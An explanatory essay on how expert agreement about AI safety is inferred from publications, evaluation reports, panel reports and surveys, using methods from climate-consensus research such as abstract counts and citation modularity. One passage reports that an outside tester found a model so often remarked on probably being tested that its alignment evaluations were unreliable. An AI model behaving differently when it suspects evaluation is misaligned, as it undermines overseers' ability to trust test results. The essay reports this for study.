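# How expert agreement on AI safety is inferred from publications, evaluation reports and assessment reports

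## What it means to say that experts agree

Expert agreement is the share of a defined expert community that accepts a stated claim. Politicians, journalists and researchers often appeal to it in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, but hardly any of them have asked every expert about the claim. They infer agreement from papers, test reports on particular models, the reports of international panels, and occasionally surveys. Climate scientists have been making this kind of inference for longer and have better methods. In AI, people often write "experts agree" without specifying what they mean.

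Take the sentence "experts agree that current safeguards are inadequate", safeguards being the training, filters and monitoring that developers use to stop a model from helping with, say, a cyberattack. The sentence could report any of four facts:

- most experts believe it, and would say so in confidence;
- most publications on the subject affirm it;
- a panel of experts agreed to print it;
- the evidence supports it, whatever anybody has so far believed or published.

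What experts believe can differ from what they publish, because researchers do not write down everything they think. Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, point out that the exact statement being tested may not appear anywhere in the literature, and that papers spread over several years do not show what scientists think now. For example, someone who breaks a model's safeguards may publish only the method of attack and its success rate. She and everyone she cites may think the safeguards are hopeless, though none of them has written it down. Conversely, if one productive group held that view and everyone else worked on other things, most papers on safeguards would affirm it even though most experts might not share it.

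A panel's text can also hide wide differences in belief. In May 2026 more than 100 participants from 13 countries met in Singapore to discuss what AI safety researchers should work on. The resulting document, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026), reports "a high level of expert agreement on research priorities". The priorities range from cyberattacks and biological weapons through child safety and mental health to loss of control over AI systems. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts published the same summer, asked participants to pick the three risks, out of 24, that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralization at 23.5%. (Random picks would give each risk 12.5%.) The study describes this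 as "dispersion rather than consensus". The two results do not contradict each other, because different people answered different questions. A simple explanation that fits both is that experts can endorse a list long enough to include everyone's main worry much more easily than a ranking. Panels can also hide disagreement on purpose. Miller, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, notes that a community of experts may do so to protect its reputation or the public's trust in science.

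The gap between agreement and evidence matters most for safety. Casper and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an outside tester, examined Claude 4.6, a model from the developer Anthropic. The model remarked so often on probably being in a test that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not give reliable evidence of alignment, meaning whether the model really behaves as its developers intend. Suppose that every test report on such a model recorded good behaviour and reassured every expert who read it. Publications and expert beliefs would both favour the conclusion that the model is aligned, but the evidence would still not support it.

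### Scientific consensus

In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) defines scientific consensus as general agreement among the experts in a field, based on rigorous evidence that has accumulated over time. The definition requires both agreement and supporting evidence. A poll of experts does not meet it on its own, and neither does strong evidence that most of the field has yet to take in. A panel's report or a set of papers that agree is at best a sign that a consensus exists.

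Writers differ on how much agreement a consensus requires. Miller reports that, for the philosopher Aviezer Tucker, a consensus allows no dissent at all within the expert community. Miller thinks this is too strict, since any large community will contain a few dissenters. Some scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, for example, and nobody concludes that the question is open. He asks instead whether the view is well institutionalized and the dissent marginal. Dellsén, in *Disagreement and Consensus in Science*, thinks 51% agreement is too little and 100% is too much, and doubts that any single number is right for all contexts. He also raises an awkward case in which only a bare majority, or even a minority, holds the view, but that group includes everyone who shapes what the field investigates and publishes. It is natural to call this a consensus too, although a head count would not identify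 it as one.

Medical panels have to set a threshold for agreement before they vote, and these thresholds vary widely. In *Treatment decision for recurrences in non-small cell lung cancer*, a statement needed a rating of at least 7 out of 9 from at least 80% of the panel. The *U-CHANGE Project*, on urothelial cancer, set the threshold at 75%. *Diagnosis, Treatment and Long-Term Management of Vitamin B12 Deficiency in Adults* required only that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval reach 50%. *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting consensus exercises, acknowledges that no gold standard exists and suggests that the threshold should depend on the stakes, with a high one for infection control in surgery and a lower one for a list of research priorities.

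The measured level of agreement also depends on the method. Vickers and colleagues asked 20,085 scientists whether science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that COVID-19 is caused by a virus. Of the 6,807 who answered, 93.2% agreed. The researchers attribute part of the shortfall to contrarians, inattentive respondents and people who think nothing in science is beyond doubt, and they propose that a figure of about 93% indicates a solid consensus when measured by their method. A 97% threshold may therefore be reasonable for some methods but not others.

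Dellsén distinguishes three attitudes that experts can share, namely belief, credence (a degree of belief) and acceptance (a policy of treating something as true in a given context). A group has a credence-consensus, roughly, when a sufficiently high proportion of its members have credences within some small margin ε of the same number c. The difference between belief and credence matters a great deal for forecasts. Suppose nearly every AI researcher put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this decade between 8% and 12%. With c at 10% and ε at 2 percentage points, they would agree closely, but almost none of them would believe that the catastrophe is coming. A yes-or-no poll would then produce the headline "experts agree there will be no catastrophe", which is accurate but badly misleading. Experts can also accept a claim without believing it. Safety staff who can no longer rule out that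 their model would help with a biological attack may all treat it as dangerous while privately doubting that it is.

### Four questions inside "Is AI dangerous?"

Experts can only agree on a specific claim, but "Is AI dangerous?" combines at least four questions. The example of biological weapons illustrates them well.

Experts can agree on different kinds of claim about AI and biological weapons. One is an empirical claim about whether present models give a novice real uplift in making such a weapon. (Uplift is how much a model raises a person's success at a harmful task, compared with the tools they had before.) Another is a forecast. Casper and colleagues write that a major AI-enabled biological attack "may be possible within months or years", which is cautious enough that people with very different probabilities in mind could accept it. A third is a value judgement about how much of this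 risk is worth bearing for benefits such as faster medical research. A fourth is a policy recommendation, such as making companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders.

Experts who agree on every test result about uplift can still disagree about a forecast, about whether a risk is unacceptable, or about what to recommend, because each step needs a premise that the previous one did not supply. A forecast based on test results also requires assumptions about the next models, how many people would try to misuse them, and how fast defences improve. Judging the forecast risk "unacceptable" requires weighing harms against benefits, and technical expertise confers no special authority on that question. A recommendation requires all of this plus a view on whether the measure would work and who would pay for it.

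The history of genetically modified crops shows that debate can continue after scientists agree on a factual question. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) describes how decades of studies converged on the finding that approved crops pose no greater health risk than conventional ones. The debate continued, but much of it moved to questions of ethics, economics and governance, which toxicology could do little to answer.

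*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers treaties that would hold back AI development until a council of experts finds that the risk has fallen far enough. It does not specify what the states would ask the council, and it acknowledges that the states might collectively be more or less cautious than the council. Even unanimous agreement within the council would therefore not settle whether to lift the limits.

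People who disagree about the facts can also agree on what to do, so agreement on action does not establish agreement on the facts. Bommasani regards this kind of agreement as one of the more promising routes to consensus in AI. For example, researchers who disagree about whether near-term or long-term risks deserve priority can still both want better tools for measuring risk. He gives a related example from the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which found high-level agreement that the risk from openly released models should be judged by how much they add to existing risk, although experts disagree on how much that is. Agreement on how to judge the risk is useful, but it is a mistake to cite it as agreement on how large the risk is.

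A document can itself make it easy to mistake agreement on one question for agreement on another. Casper and colleagues present theirs as a scientific consensus on research priorities and "not a policy document", but its executive summary includes the judgement that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for AI developers. This policy claim may well be right, but the agreement on research priorities does not support it.

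### What the sources record

Five kinds of document serve as evidence of what experts think, and most of them were written for some other purpose.

A paper records what its authors found and chose to argue. An evaluation report records how one version of an AI model behaved in one set-up when a developer, institute or outside tester tested it. The report can be excellent evidence about safeguards even if it contains only the testers' opinions. Similar results in ten evaluation reports don't by themselves show that experts agree.

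In an assessment report, a panel reviews the existing evidence on many questions and states what that evidence supports. The main example in AI is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which has a writing team of over 100 independent experts and an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and intergovernmental organisations. The report acknowledges that its contributors "differ on some points". It records the wording that the team could publish together. Bommasani classes the 2025 edition as evidence synthesis, meaning that its writers can identify an existing consensus, but the process was not designed to form one.

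A survey directly records what individuals believe, but it covers only those who answered, and only the questions as worded. A signed statement shows that certain people were willing to sign a text. It doesn't show what share of the people asked agreed to sign, because a reader can't tell those who refused from those who were never asked. A list of contributors, like the one at the front of the Singapore document, is weaker still as a record of belief. The people on it took part in several rounds of feedback, which is some evidence that they broadly support the document, but not that each of them accepts every priority in it.

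### From texts to a statement about experts

Drawing a conclusion about experts from documents like these takes six steps: stating the claim, defining the community, collecting the texts, identifying the position each text takes, accounting for dependence between the texts, and reporting the result with its basis. A failure at any step makes the conclusion unreliable, even if the others are done carefully.

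"Current safeguards are inadequate" is too vague a statement to test for agreement because it leaves out which safeguards are meant and what they protect against. Casper and colleagues describe the safeguards on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, as relatively easy to remove. For child sexual abuse material, they call the science comparatively mature and say the problem is largely one of adoption. An expert could agree with the statement as a description of what companies do but disagree with it as a description of what is technically possible. Small changes in wording can matter as much. At CONICET, Argentina's public research institution, only 78% of respondents agreed with the COVID-19 statement. When Vickers and colleagues followed up with a Spanish version that referred to what the evidence shows and omitted "beyond reasonable doubt", 142 of 143 respondents agreed.

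The choice of which community to survey can determine the result. Vickers and colleagues left out scientists in industry, partly because their email addresses are seldom public. This probably did little harm when the question was the cause of COVID-19. In AI, it would exclude the people who build and test the most capable models, but including industry scientists would bring in people with a commercial stake in the answer.

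Collecting texts requires a sampling frame, the list from which one draws the papers to count, and papers missing from the list cannot affect the result. A long list can still contain little evidence on a given question. Bommasani observes that NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, received over 25,000 submissions in 2025, while evidence on basic questions such as what people use AI models for remained minimal. A cutoff date also excludes later evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* drew on evidence published before December 2025, so it could not include the test results for Claude Mythos Preview, the later Anthropic model whose cyber capabilities Casper and colleagues single out.

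Someone then has to read each text and decide what position it takes on the claim. If a paper reports that an attack got past a filter in a third of attempts, one reader will count it as affirming that the filter is inadequate. Another will count it as a no-position paper, which is a publication on the subject that neither affirms nor denies the claim. With enough papers like this, the rule for classifying them determines the measured percentage of agreement.

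Sources are dependent to the extent that they share data, methods, authors or interests, and so can be wrong together. The two panel documents discussed here are an example. Casper and colleagues drew their research proposals partly from the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs that report, sits on the Singapore steering committee, and Casper and Mindermann helped write the report's 2025 edition. These links don't discredit either document, but they make agreement between the two weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected panels would be.

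Errors can also arise in how agreement is reported. Vickers and colleagues show that the same answers produce four different agreement figures depending on two scoring decisions, one of which is whether to leave out neutral votes. Under the ACCORD guidance, panels should therefore define consensus beforehand and explain their definition. Climate assessments go further by including a traceable account, a written explanation that lets a reader follow a finding back to its sources. By these standards, the sentence about safeguards would state how many papers on open-weight models published before a given date affirm that a skilled attacker can remove the safeguards, how many deny it, and how many take no position.

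## Inferring agreement from publications and citations

Researchers who infer agreement from the literature mostly either read many papers and count how many affirm a claim, or study which papers cite each other without considering what they conclude. Climate scientists, historians and sociologists developed both methods on questions such as what causes global warming and whether smoking causes cancer. Neither method transfers easily to AI safety, mainly because of how people in the field choose their topics and where they publish.

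### Counting abstracts

Suppose a team wants to know how widely the literature supports the claim that a skilled attacker can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Reading thousands of papers in full would take years, so the team will probably read only the abstracts.

It starts with search terms. "Jailbreak", the usual word for getting around a model's safeguards, will mostly bring up attacks, and people tend to publish the attacks that worked. "Tamper-resistant" will mostly bring up defences. A search can therefore favour one answer before anyone has read a paper. Next come the inclusion rules, which remove duplicates, papers on other subjects and perhaps papers without peer review. (Some counts also filter papers by their authors' credentials, which raises the separate problem of who counts as an expert.)

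The team then needs rating categories. The minimum is affirm, deny and no position, and many counts also separate explicit from implicit endorsement. A paper implicitly endorses a claim if its argument only makes sense when the claim is true. For example, a proposal for model weights that resist tampering presumably relies on the claim that ordinary weights do not. Many of the hard judgements concern implicit endorsement.

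Two people should rate each abstract independently, without seeing the authors' names. Their raw rate of agreement can be misleading because some agreement happens by chance. If 600 of 1,000 papers take no position, 380 affirm the claim and 20 deny it, two raters who assigned labels at random in those proportions would still agree on about half of the papers, because 0.6² + 0.38² + 0.02² ≈ 0.505. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that agreement could exceed chance. In this example, raters who agree on 80% of the papers score (0.80 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.6. When raters disagree, they usually compare their reasons, and a third person decides any cases they can't settle.

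Finally, the team has to choose a denominator. Of all 1,000 papers, 38% affirm the claim, but among the 400 that take a position, the share is 95%. The team could also accurately report that 98% of the papers do not deny the claim. The 38% measures how often abstracts affirm the claim. Applying the 95% to the whole field assumes that authors who took no position would divide in the same way as those who did. Reading the 98% as the field's level of agreement counts every author who took no position as agreeing.

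The 95% figure is also sensitive to rating errors, because so few papers deny the claim. If the raters misread as denials 2% of the 600 papers that take no position, they add 12 false denials to the 20 real ones, and endorsement among papers rated as taking a position falls to 92%.

### Two counts of climate papers

Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, published the best-known early count in 2004, in a short essay called *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*. She examined 928 abstracts from 1993 to 2003 that came up in a journal database under "global climate change", and checked whether they accepted that humans were causing most of the recent warming. She sorted them into six categories: explicit endorsement, evaluation of impacts, proposals for mitigation, methods, research on past climates, and rejection. She counted the first three categories, which made up 75% of the sample,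 as accepting the claim explicitly or implicitly. No paper rejected the claim, and the remaining 25% dealt with methods or past climates and took no position.

The absence of rejections is the most reliable part of this result. The 75% figure depends on how one interprets papers on topics such as crop yields in a warmer world. The author of such a paper clearly accepted the warming but may have had no view on its cause.

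John Cook and colleagues ran a much larger count in 2013, published as *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*. They searched for "global warming" and "global climate change" and kept 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011. Two volunteers rated each abstract without seeing who wrote it. They used a seven-point scale that ran from explicit endorsement that put the human share of the warming above half to explicit rejection that put it below half. The two raters at first disagreed on 33% of the endorsement ratings. After they compared notes, 16% remained in dispute, and a third person decided those.

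Cook's team also emailed 8,547 authors and asked them to rate their own papers, judging the whole paper instead of the abstract. The 1,200 who replied rated 2,142 papers.

| Count | Papers | Endorse | No position | Reject | Endorsement among papers with a position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oreskes | 928 | 75% | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| Cook and colleagues, raters | 11,944 | 32.6% | 66.4% | 0.7% | 97.1% |
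| Cook and colleagues, authors | 2,142 | 62.7% | 35.5% | 1.8% | 97.2% |

(A further 0.3% of the abstracts in the raters' count expressed uncertainty about the cause, and Cook's team included them among the papers with a position.)

The 97% is therefore a share of the third of abstracts that took a position. The authors' ratings of their own papers are a good check on this figure, because the authors knew what they had meant, and their ratings gave nearly the same result. However, only 14% of the authors replied, and they may not be typical. Their ratings also showed that abstracts often omit a paper's position. For the same 2,142 papers, the raters found no position in 62.5% of the abstracts, while the authors rated only 35.5% of the papers as taking no position.

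### Tol's critique

In a 2014 reanalysis, the economist Richard Tol argued that the search had produced an unrepresentative sample full of irrelevant papers, that the ratings were inconsistent, and that Cook's team had mistaken a change in the mix of topics for a rise in endorsement. He also estimated how many errors remained after the raters had reconciled their differences, and his correction for those errors lowered the 97% figure to about 91%.

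Cook and colleagues replied that the correction contained a basic calculation error. It implied about 300 extra papers rejecting human-caused warming, which Tol had not found. The raters had classified nearly 8,000 papers as silent and only 78 as rejections, so reclassifying just 4% of the silent papers as rejections would multiply the rejections fivefold and lower endorsement to about 90%.

Cook's team has the stronger argument about the arithmetic. A tired rater is much more likely to misread a paper that takes no position as implicit endorsement than as rejection, so there is no good reason to assume that errors are spread evenly between the two. Tol accepted that the literature overwhelmingly supports the view that humans are causing global warming. His complaint about irrelevant papers is harder to dismiss. An engineer who writes about solar panels probably accepts that humans are warming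 the planet, but she hasn't investigated it. Her paper is some evidence of what people who publish on climate believe, but it provides almost no evidence about the climate. The same is true of papers that address the cause of warming but reuse data that others have already analysed.

### What silence shows

Other critics thought 97% was too low. James Powell, a geologist, argued that scientists stop stating what everyone in their field accepts. Geologists, for example, rarely write that they endorse plate tectonics. On this view, scientists who reject a claim will usually say so, and a count should look for rejections and treat all other papers as accepting the claim. Powell found five rejections among more than 24,000 papers from 2013 and 2014. In 2021, Mark Lynas and colleagues found four in a random sample of 2,718 climate papers and concluded that agreement in the literature exceeded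 99%.

An abstract that takes no position on a claim is evidence that the claim is settled only if authors are more likely to leave out a position when it is settled than when it is open. There is decent evidence of this in climate science. Researchers argued in print for decades about whether humans were causing global warming, and during the years that Cook's team covered, the share of abstracts without a position grew while rejections stayed rare. But some of those abstracts came from papers that rejected the claim. When authors rated their whole papers, the number endorsing it rose from 791, based on abstracts, to 1,342, and the number rejecting it rose from 12 to 39. It would therefore be wrong to count every paper whose abstract takes no position as an endorsement.

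Silence in publications is much weaker evidence of agreement in a young field. Nearly all papers that propose new ways to find out what the internal parts of a language model represent would omit the probability of an AI catastrophe, whether the researchers considered the question settled or open, or had never thought about it. If 98% of such papers would omit it in a settled field and 97% in a divided one, each omission multiplies the odds that the field is settled by 98/97, an increase of about 1%. AI researchers have also not had decades to debate the question in journals and then stop. Without that earlier debate, readers cannot tell whether the question was settled or the journals never took it up.

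### Citation networks

Counting requires judging what each paper claims. Shwed and Bearman (2010), in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, tried to measure how contested a question is without that judgement. They treated papers as points and citations as links, and looked for clusters of papers that cite one another much more than they cite the rest. Rival camps mostly build on their own work. Once a question is settled, researchers start to build on the same results, and the divisions between camps become less prominent in the network as a whole.

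Modularity, written Q, measures how strongly a network divides into clusters. If one ignores the direction of the citations, the formula is

Q = Σ [ L_c / m − (d_c / 2m)² ]

The sum runs over the clusters. Here m is the number of links in the whole network, L_c is the number inside cluster c, and d_c is the number of link ends attached to the papers in c. The first term is the share of all links that are inside the cluster. The second is the share expected inside it by chance, if every paper kept its number of links but linked to papers at random.

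For example, six papers might form two groups of three, with each paper linked to both others in its group and a single link joining the groups. Then m = 7, each group has L = 3 and d = 7, and Q = 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²) ≈ 0.36. With four more links between the groups, m = 11 and each group has d = 11, so Q = 2 × (3/11 − (11/22)²) ≈ 0.05. Almost no division is then visible in the network, although each group still has its three internal links.

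In 2013, when the US Supreme Court heard a case on same-sex marriage, Justice Scalia said that sociologists disagreed considerably about how children of same-sex couples fare. In *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes*, adams and Light (2015) used the method to test this claim. They collected 19,430 publications and divided them into overlapping periods, whose lengths followed the typical age of the work being cited at the time. For each period, they used an algorithm to find clusters, calculated the modularity, and scaled it by the logarithm of the number of papers, because modularity also depends on the size of the network. The score was high until the mid-1980s, dropped sharply over the next decade and stayed low.

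Their search had also picked up many irrelevant papers, such as twin studies comparing siblings of the same sex. So they repeated the analysis on papers within one, two or three citation steps of the literature that court briefs and a statement in the journal *Pediatrics* had relied on. They found the same pattern, although agreement seemed to come later in the narrower samples.

A low score does not show what a field has agreed on, so adams and Light read the most cited 10% of papers from four periods to find out. The early papers had mixed findings, and the later ones overwhelmingly found no difference between these children and others. This check was sensible, but it required the reading and judging that the method was supposed to avoid.

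Shwed and Bearman found that questions close in different ways, and their reply to critics, *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (2012), summarises three patterns. Climate research followed a spiral, in which recent answers quickly raised new questions in new areas. Research on smoking in the 1950s was cyclical and kept returning to the same questions. Research on autism and vaccines showed a flat pattern, which they attribute to scientists answering irrelevant criticism from outside. The autism case illustrates how a field can keep publishing papers on a question that its own members hardly dispute, and a reader who sees only the number of papers could mistake the question for a controversial one.

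The timing of official statements matches these curves only loosely. According to adams and Light, the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking and cancer came before modularity had settled, while the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change came well after. The date of a panel's report is therefore a poor guide to when researchers came to agree.

### When modularity misleads

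Modularity can change for reasons unrelated to agreement. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields*, a study of two decades of HIV/AIDS research in two journals, linked papers that shared references and found that modularity generally rose between 1988 and 2008. Specialisation, with virologists and social scientists working on separate problems, is a more likely explanation than growing uncertainty about HIV. Modularity also dropped sharply in both journals after they began to label articles by discipline in 1999. A fall in modularity therefore needs other supporting evidence before one can interpret it as consensus.

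A fall in modularity can also reflect agreement on something other than a factual claim. *Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice?* reports that modularity in research on the journal impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles, fell from above 0.7 to below 0.4 during the 1990s and 2000s. The paper's interpretation is that the development of such indicators had somewhat consolidated, and a handbook and an influential textbook published at about the same time support this. Researchers in a field can settle on a tool and a set of problems while still disagreeing about whether the tool is any good.

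Separate clusters do sometimes indicate a real dispute. *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence*, on diets for people with heart disease, traced the disagreement between reviews largely to their selection of different evidence. It cites a similar finding about salt, where papers for and against the benefits of eating less formed two almost separate bodies of work. In such cases, the camps may be reading different studies rather than interpreting the same facts differently. A citation network can reveal this, but a count of conclusions would miss it.

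The best-known objection concerns hostile citations. *Detecting Communities through Network Data* (Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark 2012) points out that the method treats every citation as a positive tie and a lack of citations as disagreement, although authors also cite work to attack it. In the literature on same-sex parents, for example, a 2012 article by the sociologist Mark Regnerus disputed the consensus, and several opposing papers cited it solely to rebut it. Each rebuttal adds a link between the two camps, which lowers the modularity, so a vigorous dispute could be mistaken for agreement.

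Shwed and Bearman replied that their critics had misunderstood the purpose of the clusters, and that sorting citations into friendly and hostile would require expert judgement and so prevent an unbiased measurement. They are right about that drawback, but leaving citations unsorted is still a problem. It is likely to be worst in small fields with a few prominent opponents, where a modest number of rebuttals can change the shape of the network. *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility*, a study of climate scientists and contrarians, describes negative citations as relatively frequent.

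### Classifying citations and using language models

*Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature*, a 2021 study of more than four million articles, used an automated search to find signs of dispute, such as "contradict" or "controversy", in sentences that cite other work. It found the most disagreement in the social sciences and humanities and the least in mathematics and computer science. Much of AI safety research belongs to computer science, so a low rate of open disagreement there may reflect how computer scientists write as much as what they think.

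Scite, a commercial citation index, uses a trained language model to label citations as supporting, contrasting or merely mentioning the cited work. Josh Nicholson and colleagues, who built it, estimated in 2021 that about 93% of citations merely mention the other work, 6.5% support it and less than 1% contrast with it. The majority that takes no position is even larger than in counts of abstracts, where it is already a problem.

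General-purpose language models can now also do the rating. Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues reported in 2023 that ChatGPT was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers at labelling tweets and news articles, in tasks that included identifying a text's stance. Eddie Guo and colleagues used OpenAI's models to screen over 24,000 titles and abstracts for inclusion in six medical reviews. The models were right about 91% of the time, but they selected only 76% of the papers that the human reviewers had included.

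Those models are several generations old, and current ones probably do better. The gap between 91% and 76% would still matter with a better model, because overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance on a rare category. In the example of 1,000 papers, a model that labelled every denial as silence and made no other mistakes would be 98% accurate, but according to its labels, 100% of the papers with a position would affirm the claim. Anyone who uses a language model for this should report how many of the known rejections it found, and test it on enough of them for that figure to be meaningful.

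### Two reviews of AI safety

Two literature reviews by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh provide something like the corpus needed for a count of abstracts. For the earlier one, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), they searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work on 1 November 2023 for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. After screening, they kept 383.

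"AI Safety for Everyone" reviews AI safety papers to examine whether the field is mainly about existential risk, the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It sorts the papers by the type of risk they address and finds that most concern ordinary engineering problems. The largest category is noise and outliers, meaning systems that fail on messy or unusual data, with 110 papers, followed by lack of monitoring (72) and system misspecification (66). The smallest category, undesirable behaviour, has 20 papers, including those that discuss existential risk directly.

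The review gives these 20 papers as 4.2%, which is their share of 475 category assignments. There are more assignments than papers because a paper could belong to more than one of the eight categories. As a share of the 383 papers, the 20 would be 5.2%, and the 110 on noise and outliers would be 28.7% instead of 23.2%.

The 4.2% figure does not show that few experts worry about extinction, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh do not claim that it does. Someone who writes about noisy data has not denied that AI could be catastrophic. Researchers choose topics partly because they can make progress on them, and noisy data is much easier to study experimentally than human extinction. The review also splits work relevant to catastrophic risk across categories. It placed most papers about AI systems whose goals differ from what people want, a central concern for many who fear a catastrophe, under "lack of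 control enforcement", which had 57 papers.

The search terms probably affected the ranking too. "Robust" is the standard word for a classifier that tolerates noise, and the search terms did not include "catastrophic", "harm" or "risk".

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's sample cannot be used to measure agreement, because they excluded papers whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI. That rule is reasonable in a review of safety research, but a paper arguing that the need is exaggerated would probably have been excluded. If someone counted the remaining papers as Oreskes counted papers on mitigation, treating work on a problem as implicit acceptance that the problem exists, the rule would guarantee that all 383 counted as endorsing the need for AI safety.

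The later and much larger review, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), mapped 3,550 papers up to 9 July 2025 to see where AI safety overlaps with AI ethics, a neighbouring field that studies issues such as discrimination and accountability. The 1,770 ethics papers are the proceedings of that field's two main conferences since 2018. AI safety has no equivalent conference, so the 1,780 safety papers consist of the 383 from the earlier review and another 1,397 from 35 organisations and some individual researchers. One author read the titles and abstracts in random order and assigned each paper up to three categories of risk and of mitigation.

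System misspecification was the most common type of risk in the larger safety corpus, replacing noise and outliers. The field may have changed in the extra 20 months, and the researchers had also refined their categories. But most of the papers now came from AI companies, safety institutes and research groups instead of a database search, and this alone could change the ranking. Where papers are sampled from can affect what a field appears to study, so it can also affect what the field appears to believe.

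Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the language of the two groups has grown more similar over the years, with safety papers moving towards ethics papers more than the reverse. They suggest that the two groups' papers may be converging in meaning, but warn that AI writing tools may have made everyone's prose more alike. Even a real convergence would only be in subject matter, since two abstracts on whether companies should release model weights can use nearly the same words and reach opposite conclusions.

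Neither review measures agreement on risk, because neither records whether each paper affirms or denies a specific claim about risk. Someone could classify the 1,780 safety papers this way, but the result would depend heavily on the claim. "A skilled attacker can remove the safeguards of an open-weight model" would probably work fairly well, because researchers test it directly and a failed attack would be worth reporting. Almost none of the papers would take a position on "Advanced AI poses a serious risk of human extinction", and those that did would mostly be by people who had chosen to write about extinction.

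The citation method would also have trouble. The earlier review found only about ten papers a year from 2015 to 2017, and adams and Light left out the early years of their own literature because a few papers could change the modularity score widely. With more papers, the ethics and safety groups might well form separate clusters. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe how groups that work in parallel can rediscover each other's concepts without citing each other. The missing citations would raise the modularity score even if the two groups agreed on every fact, and the score would fall if they began citing each other to argue.

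### What the samples leave out

AI researchers often publish first as preprints, papers posted online before peer review, and some of these are never formally published. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they could include only the preprints they found through citations, and that they may have missed important work by companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Their later review adds papers from both. Including company papers brings in the people who know the most capable models best, but it also gives the companies some influence over the result, since an employer can decide which findings to release. The effect on a count is hard to predict, because a report that a model is dangerous can embarrass its developer but can also advertise how capable the model is.

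Self-selection is a bigger problem in AI safety than in climate science. A climatologist who doubts that humans are causing global warming still studies the climate, so a search for climate papers will include her work. An AI researcher who thinks the risk of catastrophe is negligible will usually work on something other than safety, such as making models faster, and a search for safety papers will miss him. The 35 organisations in the 2026 corpus also include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose staff work on catastrophic risks because they take them seriously. A high rate of endorsement in such a sample would be weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

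Critics who do write about the subject often do so outside journals. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cite a blog post on Medium by the linguist Emily Bender as an example of scepticism about what the AI safety community contributes. The 2026 map excludes blog posts, mostly because they lack usable metadata. This also excludes LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where many of the people most worried about AI publish their arguments. The omissions affect both sides, and there is no good reason to expect them to cancel out. Adding the posts would create a different problem, because one person can write many of them in the time it takes to publish a paper.

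## Deciding who counts as an expert

Counting people instead of texts stops a few prolific authors from dominating the result. But it requires deciding which people to count, and reasonable choices can produce very different figures for the same field.

### Ways to draw the boundary

Most studies identify experts by their publication records. *Consensus on consensus* (Cook, Oreskes and colleagues, 2016), a review of surveys about the cause of global warming, defines an expert as a scientist who has published peer-reviewed research on climate. Anyone can check who meets such a definition, and it covers most academics who work on the subject. But it leaves out people who rarely publish papers, which in AI includes many of the engineers who train and test models. Requiring a minimum number of papers also removes most junior researchers. Citation counts narrow the group further, to people whose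 work others use. They favour older researchers, large subfields and popular views, since people with unpopular views have fewer like-minded colleagues to cite them.

Conference author lists are a convenient source of thousands of names, and the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers relied on them. They include a student who was fourth author of a paper on image compression, but not a virologist who has spent twenty years studying the pathogens that an AI model might help someone make. Selecting people by job brings in company staff and government testers who publish nothing, but misses anyone who studies AI safety in their spare time or under another job title.

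The simplest method is to ask people whether they are experts, but this counts people who overrate their expertise and misses those who underrate it. Researchers can check the answers against publication records. In *Consensus revisited*, Myers, Doran and colleagues (2021) surveyed geoscientists, then counted the climate papers published by those who had called themselves climate experts. They confirmed 153 people as experts.

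Experts can also nominate one another. This finds people whom insiders respect even though they have published little, but it tends to miss anyone outside the nominators' circle. Governments can nominate people from countries that publish little, but they may avoid their own critics. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on its scientific panel on AI, the selection of the 40 members took account of government nominations and the balance of regions and genders as well as expertise. These criteria suit a body that advises every country, but they make the panel a poor sample of AI researchers.

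### How expertise changed the climate figures

In 2009, Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman published a survey of Earth scientists, mostly at American universities and research agencies. They invited 10,257 people and 3,146 replied. Asked whether human activity is a significant contributing factor in changing global temperatures, 82% said yes. To be in the most expert group, respondents had to name climate science as their area of expertise, and more than half of their peer-reviewed papers from the past five years had to be about climate change. Only 79 people met both conditions, and 75 of the 77 who answered the question said yes (97.4%).

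Because the group was so small, the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval is about 91%. The question was also easy to agree with, since a factor can be significant without being the main one. Myers and colleagues repeated the survey ten years later and asked about a stronger claim, that the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity. Of the 153 confirmed experts, 98.7% agreed, including all those who had published at least 20 climate papers between 2015 and 2019.

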